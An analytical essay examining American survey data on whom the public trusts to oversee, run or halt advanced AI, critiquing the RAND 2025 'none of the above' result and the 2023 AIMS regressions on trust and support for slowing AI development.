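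The ranking varied with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on whether they knew what current AI can already do. The 24% with high scores put international scientific organisations first and independent ones second, while the 15% with low scores put the companies first. Among high scorers, 72% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait for confirmation that it is safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among low scorers and was not in the top three among high scorers. People who know more about AI seem more likely to want strict conditions on it, and may have more faith that regulators could apply them.

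Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, people most often chose AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact and 35% among people who had never used AI. Adults who wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed were also the most likely to trust nobody. Advocates of a pause may therefore find that their most likely supporters are the hardest to satisfy about who enforces it. Trusting a body for guidance is a much smaller step than trusting it with control, which the RAND survey of 2025 asked about directly.

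### Trusted to advise or trusted to decide

Scientific bodies may do well in these surveys because people think they are competent and have no product to sell, or because they have never blocked a popular product or put anyone out of work. Zhang and Dafoe asked only about the public interest and left competence, transparency and honesty to later studies. In the survey of researchers, Zhang and colleagues noted that the most trusted organisations played only a small role in developing and managing AI.

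A lack of power can't fully explain which institutions people trusted. The US military is extremely powerful, yet it ranked second in 2018. People also trusted tech companies more than the civilian government, even though the companies already had far more influence over AI.

American public health offers better evidence of how people view scientists inside powerful institutions. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. People were considerably more confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies were providing trustworthy information than that the agencies' leaders were. On specific topics, they also had more confidence in professional associations than in the agencies. Working for a powerful agency evidently has not ruined the scientists'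 reputation. But dislike of power and dislike of politics would both produce this result, because the leaders make the decisions and answer to politicians, while the associations have no power to give orders.

Americans also trust scientists' motives more than their decisions. APS News (2024) reported a Pew survey in which 76% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public's interests. In the same survey, only 58% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans thought scientists were better than other people at making decisions on scientific policy issues. The figures on decision-making are more relevant to a body that would decide whether a company may train its next model.

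Some of those decisions would be about values rather than science. Researchers can estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but that estimate doesn't determine how much risk to accept in return for new medicines. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 adults how future debate about AI policy should be divided between science and the public's values. On average, respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to values.

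Views of scientists also depend on their field. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national probability panel to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought the scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. An international body for AI would have to employ many of the same specialists, so it could lose some of the goodwill that people feel towards science as a whole. However, university researchers ranked first for guidance on AI safety in the Future of Life Institute's survey, so people may distinguish between researchers who study AI and those who sell it.

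### Scientists' standing with each party

In January 2019, about seven months after Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Pew found that 86% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest (Yeager, *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows*). The figure was 87% in April 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 73% in October 2023. In the latest survey, of 5,111 adults, it was 77% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

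Most of the remaining loss is among Republicans, whose confidence is still far lower than when the pandemic began. Their confidence is at 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats, and Pew has found a similar gap in every survey since 2021.

The pandemic is the closest thing to a test of what happens when scientists gain influence over everyday life. Their advice shaped rules on schools, workplaces and vaccines, and confidence in them fell, mostly in the party whose politicians objected more to those rules. An AI body that halted a popular product might lose trust in a similar way. But *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes a sharp fall in 2022 in the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. The share with at least some confidence fell much less and stayed above 80%.

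Democrats and Republicans disagree less about AI than about scientists. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Walter, the lead researcher on the comparison of AI and climate scientists, said in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". Putting a scientific body in charge of AI would give control to a profession that the parties view differently. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 29% of conservatives already trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

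The people most willing to accept scientists' authority may not be the strongest supporters of a halt. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how strongly they saw science as a source of reliable knowledge and a guide for public decisions. Of those with the highest regard for science, 75% supported research involving AI, compared with 50% of those with the lowest, although similar shares of both groups thought AI very risky for society. "Research involving AI" covers far more than the largest models, so someone could support it and still want those models stopped.

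## "None of the above": the 2025 RAND survey on who should run advanced AI

In March and April 2025, RAND, a nonprofit American research institute, asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". This question asked people to choose who should be in charge, whereas in 2018 people rated institutions one at a time and could approve of several without choosing between them.

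*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) treats that answer as a lack of opinion. It emphasises that more than half of the respondents who did name an arrangement chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. But some people may have considered every candidate and trusted none. A new body with the power to halt AI development could win over people who have no opinion yet, but it would find it much harder to persuade people who distrust every kind of body.

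### What RAND asked

The respondents belonged to the RAND American Life Panel. *The RAND American Life Panel* (Pollard and Baird, 2017) describes it as an internet panel of about 6,000 people, recruited mainly through probability sampling but partly by other means, such as referrals from existing members. RAND weighted the 2025 answers by gender, age, race, education, income and household size, but not by party or past vote, so the weighted sample may still lean politically. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of 2.2 points, and weighting makes the margin somewhat larger.

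Respondents first rated how important it was that a "responsible entity" monitor and oversee AI systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability". 78% rated this 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. They also rated how important it was for the US to lead the world in AI and how concerned they would be if China led, and 72% answered 6 or higher on each question. So at least half of the sample must have rated both oversight and US leadership 6 or higher.

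For the main question, Sargent and colleagues compiled a list of arrangements from published proposals and described each one mainly by who could run the most capable models.

| Arrangement | Who could run the most capable models | Example or template |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Operators licensed by a federal agency | Certified national AI centres |
| Foreign government | Operators registered with a foreign regulator | The European Union's AI Act |
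| Multinational partnership | Operators that meet criteria agreed by several states | An international inspectorate or a joint laboratory |
| Public-private partnership | Groups of companies, universities and public laboratories | Secure computing shared by government and approved firms |
| Private firms | Companies that follow voluntary standards | Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard |
| No oversight necessary | Anyone with the computing power, the model and the skills | – |

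These descriptions appear in the paper, but the published question lists only the names of the arrangements, which respondents saw in random order along with "none of the above". Some of the names are unclear. Americans often use "multinational" to mean a large company, so a few respondents may have thought a "multinational partnership" was an alliance of corporations. Sargent and colleagues themselves refer at one point to "AI managed by multinationals".

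### How common "none of the above" must have been

More respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer, yet more than half of those who named an arrangement chose one of the two partnerships. Together, these results imply that at least about a fifth of the sample chose "none of the above". If only 15% had, more than half of the remaining 85% would have chosen a partnership. That is over 42% of the sample, so at least one of the partnerships would have had over 21% and come first.

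By the same arithmetic, the partnerships' combined majority among people who named an arrangement could be less than 40% of all respondents. But people who like shared control had to choose between two answers. Unless at least a third of the sample chose "none of the above", a single answer covering both kinds of partnership would have beaten it.

Private firms and the US government each had what Sargent and colleagues call "moderate levels of support".

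### How the statistical model works

The researchers then looked for traits that went with each choice. They used a multinomial logit, a model for questions whose answers have no natural order. One answer serves as the baseline, in this case "none of the above", and the model compares every other answer with it. For a multinational partnership the equation is:

ln(*share choosing a multinational partnership* / *share choosing "none of the above"*) = *a* + 0.208 × *monitoring rating* + *other terms*

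The ratio on the left is the odds, and *a* is a constant. The other terms cover sex, generation, household income and the two ratings about US and Chinese leadership. The coefficient of 0.208 therefore compares people who are alike in those respects but differ in how important they think monitoring is.

Each extra point on the monitoring scale multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by *e*^0.208, or about 1.23. Going from 1 to 10 multiplies them by *e*^(9 × 0.208), or about 6.5. If, among people who rated monitoring at 1, 20 chose a partnership for every 100 who chose "none of the above", the model would predict about 130 for every 100 among otherwise similar people who rated it at 10.

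The coefficient linking concern about China to a preference for the US government is 0.135, which gives a multiple of about 3.4 by the same method. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), an earlier article on the same survey, shows that the scale for US leadership actually started at 0. If the other two scales also started at 0, each spans ten steps, and the multiples rise to about 8.0 and 3.9.

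The next table shows the results of the nine-step calculation for all the published coefficients for the three ratings. A number above 1 means that people who gave high ratings were more likely than those who gave low ones to choose the arrangement over "none of the above". Brackets mark results that chance could easily explain.

| Arrangement | Monitoring is important | US leadership is important | Concern about Chinese leadership |
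|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 6.5 | 4.3 | (0.7) |
| Public-private partnership | (1.2) | 9.5 | (1.5) |
| US government | 2.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Private firms | 0.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Foreign government | 0.04 | 8.8 | (2.8) |
| No oversight necessary | 0.06 | 11.1 | (1.0) |

### What the odds do not show

A multiple of 6.5 can correspond to a smaller increase in the share choosing a multinational partnership. One example is a woman born between 1965 and 1979 with a household income of $50,000 to $99,999, who rates both US leadership and her concern about China at 10. The published coefficients imply a 9% chance that she chooses a multinational partnership if she rates monitoring at 1, and a 38% chance, about four times as high, if she rates it at 10. Her chance of choosing a public-private partnership falls from 29% to 22%, although its monitoring coefficient is slightly positive,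 because the multinational option gains so much more.

Comparing ratings of 1 and 10 also exaggerates the differences among typical respondents. Most people rated monitoring at 6 or above, and the odds of choosing a multinational partnership are only 2.3 times as high at a rating of 10 as at a rating of 6.

The estimates are imprecise too. Sargent and colleagues report a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01 for the China coefficient, which implies that the multiple of 3.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 7 or 8. People concerned about China seem more likely to prefer the US government, but how much more likely is very uncertain.

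These figures don't show that one attitude causes another. People who trust institutions in general might both value oversight and find it easy to name an overseer. The model can't rule this out because it doesn't include party affiliation or general trust in government.

Sargent and colleagues argue that people who value monitoring seem to see multinational partnerships as particularly well suited to robust governance. But those people were also more likely to choose the US government over "none of the above", the model's baseline. The coefficient is 0.208 for multinational partnerships and 0.111 for the US government, so the odds of choosing a partnership over the US government rise by a factor of about 2.4 over nine steps of the scale. The published results don't show whether chance could explain the difference between the coefficients.

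Concern about China seems almost unrelated to whether respondents chose multinational partnerships over "none of the above". But the same coefficients imply that the odds of choosing the US government over multinational partnerships are about five times as high for respondents who rate their concern about China at 10 as for those who rate it at 1. This gives some support to the researchers' view that rivalry with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by bodies outside the United States.

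Two other surveys suggest that Americans' support for shared control is limited. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which people in both countries trusted their own government most. In *AI Governance*, a 2026 survey by the AI policy organisation Fathom, Americans favoured international coordination over full US control of artificial general intelligence by only 49% to 41%. Support for coordination dropped sharply once a question made clear that the United States would give up control. RAND's respondents did not have to consider that loss of control when they chose a multinational partnership.

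### No opinion, or no trust

Many people probably chose "none of the above" because they had no opinion. RAND offered no "not sure" option, so respondents without a view had few other choices. The subject is also unfamiliar. In the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term impact with any frequency.

Treating the answer this way has a precedent in a 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which counted "none of the above" as a form of non-response to a question about which products use technologies such as robotics. GovAI's analysis linked that kind of non-response to inattention, which it estimated from how long people took to finish the survey. But "none of the above" was a wrong answer to that question, whereas a careful respondent who is asked whom to trust can sincerely choose it.

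Distrust is also plausible, since one in five people in the Future of Life Institute's survey trusted nobody even for guidance on AI safety. RAND's results may even understate distrust, because the question asked whom people would trust *most*, and a respondent who trusted nobody could still have picked the least bad candidate.

Other respondents may have had a clear preference that was not on the list. The earlier question on oversight gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of a responsible entity, but the main question offered no non-profit. It offered no scientific organisation either, although scientists ranked first in the surveys of 2018 and 2025. The question also assumed that increasingly capable systems would be developed and asked who should run them, so "none of the above" was the natural answer for people who want a halt.

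The regression shows who was more likely to choose "none of the above", but the results fit more than one explanation. People who rated US leadership as unimportant were more likely to choose "none of the above" than any of the arrangements. They may have little interest in AI, or they may care about it and dislike the race to build it. Women and people in the poorest households were more likely than men and better-off people to choose "none of the above" over either kind of partnership. They may have felt less sure of the subject or had less reason to expect powerful institutions to serve them.

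The monitoring ratings are somewhat harder to explain by simple indifference. People who chose "none of the above" rated monitoring as more important than otherwise similar people who chose private firms or no oversight did. But someone with no real opinion might give monitoring a middling or high rating because it sounds sensible, which would produce the same pattern.

Sargent and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say that "none of the above" served as a no-opinion answer. The people who chose it probably include some who had no view, some who distrust every candidate and some whose preferred answer was missing. The published data are not enough to estimate the size of each group.

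RAND could learn a little more about why people chose "none of the above" from the answers it already has. Respondents rated how familiar they were with AI applications, and RAND used those ratings to study views on US and Chinese leadership, but did not include them in its model of governance preferences. If "none of the above" mostly means no opinion, it should be much rarer among people who know AI well. A weak link with familiarity would suggest distrust, but a strong link could reflect either explanation, because people who have never used AI may avoid it out of distrust for the companies behind it.

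A better test would randomly assign respondents to see either RAND's original list or a version that replaces "none of the above" with four answers: "not sure", "I would not trust any of these", "some other organisation" and "nobody should operate such systems". If most of the original "none of the above" share moved to "not sure", the researchers' interpretation would be right. If most moved to "I would not trust any of these", a large group of Americans would have rejected every arrangement on offer. The share choosing "nobody should operate such systems" would show how much of the apparent distrust of institutions is opposition to the technology.

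### Running AI and overseeing it

RAND asked who should "manage and operate" advanced AI, but Sargent and colleagues draw conclusions about who should oversee it. They present the results under the heading "Who should oversee advanced AI?" and describe international bodies as trusted providers of oversight. They explain that the public is likely to find a question about operating AI easier than an abstract one about governance, and that many proposals would control AI by limiting who may run it.

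That defence is reasonable if the proposal is a licence to operate, but not if it is an inspectorate, which is meant to be separate from the operator. A person might want private firms to run AI models and a federal agency to inspect them. RAND would count that person as a supporter of private firms, which suggests the opposite of their view on oversight. Another might choose a public-private partnership because it seems to offer both kinds of expertise, but object to companies helping to inspect themselves.

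The answer "no oversight necessary" adds to the confusion because it is about oversight, not about who should operate AI. Respondents who noticed it may have decided that the question was about oversight after all. Others had just answered a question about monitoring and may still have been thinking about that. Two people could therefore have picked the same arrangement but understood the question differently.

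Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 54% said the US government should make the rules for AI. In RAND's survey, fewer people chose the government to manage and operate advanced AI than chose "none of the above." The two questions offered different answer choices, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much support depends on whether the government would make rules or run AI. But people can want the government to make the rules without wanting it to run the systems. The Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 question about managing AI didn't specify whether that meant running a system or supervising it.

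The Gallup survey also suggests that most people still support oversight when the question includes a drawback. In that survey, 80% preferred keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. RAND's 78% came from a question that included no drawback.

To find out whom people would trust to halt AI development, pollsters would have to ask three separate questions: who should run the most capable systems, who should inspect them, and who should be able to order their developers to stop. Each question would need the same list of bodies, with a one-line description of each, such as "an organisation run jointly by the governments of several countries". Asking the questions in random order would show whether the first answer influences the others. Pollsters could also ask whether people expect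 the body they chose to use its power against a large company.

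## Does distrust raise or lower support for slowing AI? The 2023 AIMS survey

Distrust can raise or lower a person's support for slowing AI. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want them held back, but if they also distrust government, as many Americans do, they have a reason to doubt the officials who would have to do it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tried to separate these effects using a 2023 survey. They concluded that support for regulation is higher among people who trust government more, and lower among those who trust AI companies or AI itself more.

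The result for companies is fairly solid, but the result for government depends on which other attitudes the analysis controls for, and on counting the belief that governments *can* regulate AI as a form of trust in them. On the one question directly about trust, people who trusted governments less were more likely to support a slowdown.

### Six scores from one questionnaire

The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group that studies how people think about AI systems that might have minds, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,500 responses in all from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Bullock and colleagues used a 2023 wave of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July, shortly after the open letter that called for a pause. The respondents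 came from several commercial online panels and matched the census closely on age, gender, race, education, income and region.

The researchers averaged related questions into six scores, each running from 1 to 7.

| Score | What respondents rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a slowdown | Public campaigns to slow AI development; government regulation that slows it; opposition to such regulation (reversed) | 4.79 |
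| Support for bans | A ban on AI smarter than humans; a global ban on data centres large enough to train it; a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 4.71 |
| Trust in government | Trust in governments; whether governments can effectively enforce AI regulations; whether they have the power to regulate AI development | 4.24 |
| Trust in AI companies | Trust in companies; whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its versions | 3.34 |
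| Trust in AI itself | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |
| Perceived risk | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction; whether it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations | 4.56 |

Both policy scores average above the midpoint of 4, so the sample leaned towards slowing AI and towards banning some of it. Neither score measures support for a pause as defined here, because no item mentions a condition for starting again. The sentience ban also addresses a different worry from the other two bans, since a system could surpass human ability without feeling anything.

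One slowdown item is reversed, so we can see people's tendency to agree with any statement. Agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90. If people had answered consistently, agreement with the opposite statement would have averaged 3.10, but it averaged 3.40. The reversed item cancels some of this tendency in the slowdown score, but the ban score has no reversed item.

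Trust in companies was low on specific questions. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the survey, reports that 23% of respondents trusted AI companies to put safety over profits and 27% trusted the creators of AI to keep control of it.

### What a standardised coefficient measures

Bullock and colleagues used these scores in a regression, which estimates how strongly each one predicts support for a slowdown or for bans with the others held constant. They report standardised coefficients, which are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. This allows scores with different spreads to be compared.

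For example, the coefficient linking trust in government to support for a slowdown is 0.23. If two people differ by one standard deviation in their trust in government but match on everything else in the model, the more trusting person's predicted support for a slowdown is 0.23 standard deviations higher. One standard deviation of support is 1.56 points, so the difference is about 0.36 points on the seven-point scale.

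The researchers built the model in stages, starting with demographic traits, political orientation and how often people encountered AI or news about it. Together these explained only 6–8% of the variation in the policy scores. Adding the three trust scores raised this to 28% for a slowdown and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both. The table gives the coefficients alongside the raw correlations, which relate two scores without holding anything else fixed. Brackets mark coefficients that could easily be due to chance.

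| Predictor | Slowdown: raw correlation | Slowdown: before risk is added | Slowdown: with risk | Bans: raw correlation | Bans: before risk is added | Bans: with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.11 | (0.05) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
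| Perceived risk | 0.60 | – | 0.49 | 0.64 | – | 0.59 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk is associated with about three-quarters of a point more support for a slowdown and almost a full point more for bans. People who trust companies or AI itself are less supportive on nearly every measure, whether or not the model controls for other attitudes.

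Trust in government shows a different pattern. Its coefficients are clearly positive, but its raw correlations are close to zero, and with about 1,100 respondents, chance alone could produce a correlation of −0.05. So people who trusted government more were no more supportive of a slowdown than people who trusted it less. Trust in government predicts greater support only when the model holds trust in companies and trust in AI constant.

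### Where the positive sign comes from

People who trust one institution tend to trust others. In the AIMS data, the correlation between trust in government and trust in AI companies is 0.50, and people who trust the companies more tend to support a slowdown less. Among people with the same level of trust in companies, greater trust in government goes with more support for a slowdown. These two tendencies roughly cancel out in the raw correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown.

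A short calculation separates them. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient for trust in government is:

(*r*(government, slowdown) − *r*(companies, slowdown) × *r*(government, companies)) / (1 − *r*(government, companies)²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two scores in brackets. The second term on the top line removes the part of the government correlation that comes from trust in companies, and the bottom line corrects for the overlap between the two kinds of trust. With the published correlations, this gives:

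(−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

Holding trust in companies fixed therefore changes −0.05 to about 0.21 on its own, close to the paper's 0.23. Holding trust in AI itself fixed as well gives 0.23, even without the demographic controls.

Together, the coefficients reproduce the raw correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown. A person one standard deviation above average in trust in government is, on average, 0.50 standard deviations above average in trust in companies and 0.39 above in trust in AI. The predicted difference in slowdown support is therefore 0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39), or about −0.05.

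Both figures are valid, but they apply to different questions. For a campaigner, the useful figure is the raw correlation, which suggests that people who distrust government are no harder to persuade than anyone else. The coefficient of 0.23 is relevant to how support for slowing AI would change if government became more trusted while companies did not, provided that the relationship is causal.

The model predicts that someone one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust would score about 5.4 on support for a slowdown, compared with just over 4 for someone one standard deviation above average on all three. General distrust therefore goes with more support for slowing AI, even in this model, where trust in government has a positive coefficient. Predicted support is highest, at about 6, for someone who trusts government but distrusts both the companies and their products.

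### Trusting governments or thinking them powerful

Only one of the three items in the government score is about trust. The other two are about whether governments can enforce rules on AI and whether they have the power to regulate its development. A person could answer yes to both and still expect officials to use that power badly.

Trust in governments averaged 3.09, well below the midpoint, while the two power items averaged 4.79 and 4.84. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items in a score hang together, is 0.64 for the combined score, compared with 0.76 for trust in companies and 0.90 for trust in AI. The question about the power to regulate has a large influence on the combined score because the researchers coded "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, which spreads the answers more widely than an ordinary seven-point scale does.

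Bullock and colleagues recognised the problem and reran their models with the trust item alone. The coefficient for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the one for bans fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Both became 0.08 when perceived risk was added to the model. As the researchers emphasise, these coefficients are still positive and statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown coefficient before risk is added runs from about 0.01 to 0.17, so the link could be close to zero.

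The raw correlation between the trust item and slowdown support is −0.28, so people who trusted governments less were noticeably more supportive. The correlation between this item and trust in companies is 0.68, and the same two-predictor calculation gives:

(−0.28 + 0.41 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.68²) = −0.001 / 0.54 ≈ 0

Holding trust in companies fixed removes the negative relationship but doesn't create a positive one. Also holding trust in AI itself fixed raises the coefficient to about 0.11, and adding the paper's demographic controls lowers it to 0.09.

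The published correlations and standard deviations also imply a correlation of roughly 0.07 between slowdown support and the sum of the two power items, without the trust item. The covariance of slowdown support is about −0.37 with the total of all three items and −0.77 with the trust item, so it must be about +0.4 with the two power items together.

| What the government score includes | Raw correlation with slowdown support | With trust in companies held fixed |
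|---|---|---|
| All three items | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Trust item only | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Two power items only | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Once trust in companies is held fixed, the items about governments' power to regulate AI account for essentially all of the positive relationship with support for slowing it down. Among Americans with similar trust in the companies, those who thought governments could regulate AI were somewhat more in favour of slowing it down than those who thought governments could not. There is hardly any sign that trusting governments made the same difference.

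This makes sense, because a person who thinks that no government could enforce a slowdown may see little point in supporting one. Alternatively, people who want a slowdown may persuade themselves that it is feasible. Either way, the claim in the paper's abstract that "individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation" is misleading. Bullock and colleagues are more careful when discussing limitations, where they say that their measure may be a good proxy for governments' competence to enforce AI rules but applies less well to trust in government more broadly.

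The trust item is oddly worded. Respondents read that AI systems "include many different parts" and then rated how much they trusted parts such as governments and companies, but few people would normally think of governments as part of an AI system. The item also doesn't name the US government, so some respondents may have been thinking of China's government or of governments worldwide. People rated governments and companies on the same kind of slider, which may have inflated the 0.68 correlation between the two ratings.

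### Why the survey can't settle what causes what

Respondents filled in the questionnaire only once, so their answers can't establish the order of cause and effect. Someone who distrusts an AI company may come to see its products as dangerous and then want them slowed down, or someone may first become afraid of AI and then lose trust in the people who make it. Both would appear in the data as distrustful, worried supporters of a slowdown.

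Which coefficient to use depends on whether distrust causes worry or worry causes distrust. The coefficient for trust in companies on support for a slowdown is −0.27 before perceived risk is added to the model and −0.14 afterwards. If distrust makes people more worried, −0.14 understates its effect by leaving out the part that works through worry. If worry makes people distrustful, −0.27 overstates the effect of distrust by including some of the effect of worry. For bans, the coefficient is −0.11 before perceived risk is added and disappears afterwards. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is. That is plausible, but the data would look much the same if perceived risk affected trust instead.

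A third possibility is that some other attitude, such as a dislike of fast technological change, might lead people to distrust companies, fear AI and want to slow it down. The questions also overlap. Doubting that an AI's creators can control all its future versions is close to saying that AI is dangerous, but that answer counts towards the measure of trust in companies.

Part of the link between perceived risk and support for bans may come from some people's tendency to agree with most statements. Every item in both scores is an agree-or-disagree statement, and agreeing always raises the score, so these people will look both worried about AI and keen to ban it. The researchers checked whether a single factor could explain most of the variation in all the answers. It explained 37%, below the conventional warning level of 50%, but they accept that this check can't rule the problem out.

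Another weakness is that Bullock and colleagues tested their hypotheses on existing data, although the Sentience Institute had registered the survey's methods in advance. They could have grouped the items differently, and the treatment of the government score shows how much that choice can matter.

Experiments would give better evidence of cause. Researchers could give some respondents an account of a regulator that stopped a dangerous product and others an account of one that failed, then ask everyone about slowing AI. They could also interview the same people before and after an event that damages trust in AI companies, such as the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

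### Wanting more from a government one distrusts

Economists had been studying distrust and regulation for years before the AIMS survey. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) asked why people in countries with bad governments often want more government. Their answer was "Government is bad, but business is worse."

They supported it with a simple model. People in the model decide whether to become entrepreneurs, who each produce something worth between 0 and 1, or one-half on average. A dishonest entrepreneur also imposes a cost *e* on everyone else, by polluting or selling dangerous goods, for example. In a society where everyone is dishonest, the net benefit to society depends on the rules:

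- Without regulation, everyone becomes an entrepreneur and the net benefit is 1/2 − *e*.
- With regulation, corrupt officials demand a bribe of 1/2 for a permit. Only the more productive half of entrepreneurs find this worth paying, and the net benefit is 3/8 − *e*/2.
- If the state prohibits private enterprise altogether, the net benefit is 0.

If *e* is 1, no regulation gives −0.5, corrupt regulation about −0.13 and prohibition 0. People who know that their officials take bribes would still want more control, and would like a ban best of all. But if *e* is 0.6, no regulation gives −0.1, corrupt regulation about +0.08 and prohibition 0, so corrupt regulation is the best option. In this model, distrust of business is enough to make people want rules, but they want prohibition only if they expect the harm to be large.

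AI policy has a similar structure. Voters who expect modest harm from AI might prefer imperfect guardrails to a ban, while those who fear catastrophe might accept a ban from a government they dislike. This fits the AIMS finding that perceived risk predicts support for bans better than any kind of trust does. The model also assumes that officials, however corrupt, can keep some people out of business. Without that power, regulation would achieve nothing, which may be why belief in governments' power mattered in the AIMS data while trust in them barely did.

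Aghion and colleagues tested their ideas using international surveys. They measured distrust mainly with a question that asked whether people thought most others were trustworthy or preferred to be cautious around them. Within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to think that competition is harmful and that government should take more responsibility for providing for people. In former communist countries, distrust of others raised the probability of preferring a planned economy to a market one by four percentage points, twice the effect of unemployment or a low income. People who distrusted the government or the courts were also more likely to prefer a planned economy, much as Americans who distrusted governments in 2023 were more likely to support slowing AI.

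That last result may have the same explanation as the raw correlation in the AIMS survey. People who distrust the government usually distrust business too, so their support for state control could come entirely from their distrust of business.

Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, argued that support for intervention depends on how much people trust the state compared with companies. Their data covered more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries between 1990 and 2008. For each person, they calculated confidence in major companies and confidence in the state, which they averaged over the civil service, courts, government and parliament. They scored support for government intervention from 0 to 1 using three questions about state ownership, government responsibility and competition.

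Distrust of other people barely predicted support for state intervention on its own. The difference between a person's confidence in the state and in companies predicted it better. Going from complete confidence in companies and none in the state to the reverse raised support by 0.14. Pitlik and Kouba concluded that distrustful people don't always want more regulation, and may want less if they trust the state even less than companies. Their conclusion contradicts the claim by Aghion and colleagues that distrust increases demand for regulation even when people know the government is corrupt.

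But when Pitlik and Kouba entered the two kinds of confidence separately, confidence in companies mattered much more. Its standardised coefficient was −0.12, while the coefficient for confidence in the state was only +0.02 and could be due to chance. If people simply compared the two, the coefficients should be about the same size with opposite signs. The published figures imply that an equal fall in confidence in both would slightly raise support for intervention. This differs from their own reading of the 2008 financial crisis, that lost trust in companies would increase demand for regulation only if trust in the state did not fall even more.

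The AIMS results are similar when the trust item replaces the full government score, at −0.21 for companies and +0.09 for governments. Czeglédi discussed this imbalance in a later article and proposed that trust in the state and trust in market participants don't have equal and opposite effects because people have a biased view of the social cost of government intervention.

The average AIMS respondent doesn't quite fit either theory. On the matching sliders, respondents trusted companies slightly more than governments (3.42 versus 3.09), yet they still leaned towards government regulation that slows AI. Perhaps "business is worse" refers to the harm a business could do rather than its honesty. Someone can trust a company slightly more than Congress and still think its next model could do more damage than a badly written law.

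Distrust may also push people towards opposite extremes. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trusted others held more moderate views on government intervention and redistribution. If the same is true of AI, a distrustful public would contain more people who want a ban and more who want no regulation. A single correlation could miss this because the two groups would cancel each other out.

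### Evidence from other years

Other surveys of Americans offer some evidence that distrust and a wish to slow AI go together, but none repeats the AIMS analysis. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, people who wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed were the most likely to trust nobody for guidance, which is consistent with the negative raw correlation for the AIMS trust item.

Trust in institutions barely predicted support for developing AI in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, where all six coefficients were between −0.03 and 0.03 on a five-point scale. But support for developing AI is a different outcome from support for slowing it. In 2018 a person could distrust Facebook and still be happy for universities to develop AI, and few respondents had seen a system that anyone was proposing to slow down.

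The AIMS responses are also more than three years old. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 49% thought AI development was too fast in 2023, while 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. In the Economist/YouGov poll from the end of May 2026, 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly. The questions differ, but the group that wants AI slowed down is probably larger and more varied now, and its views on government may differ from those of the earlier group. The Sentience Institute published a summary of the 2021 and 2023 results alongside the paper on trust in 2025, but both describe opinion before most of this change.

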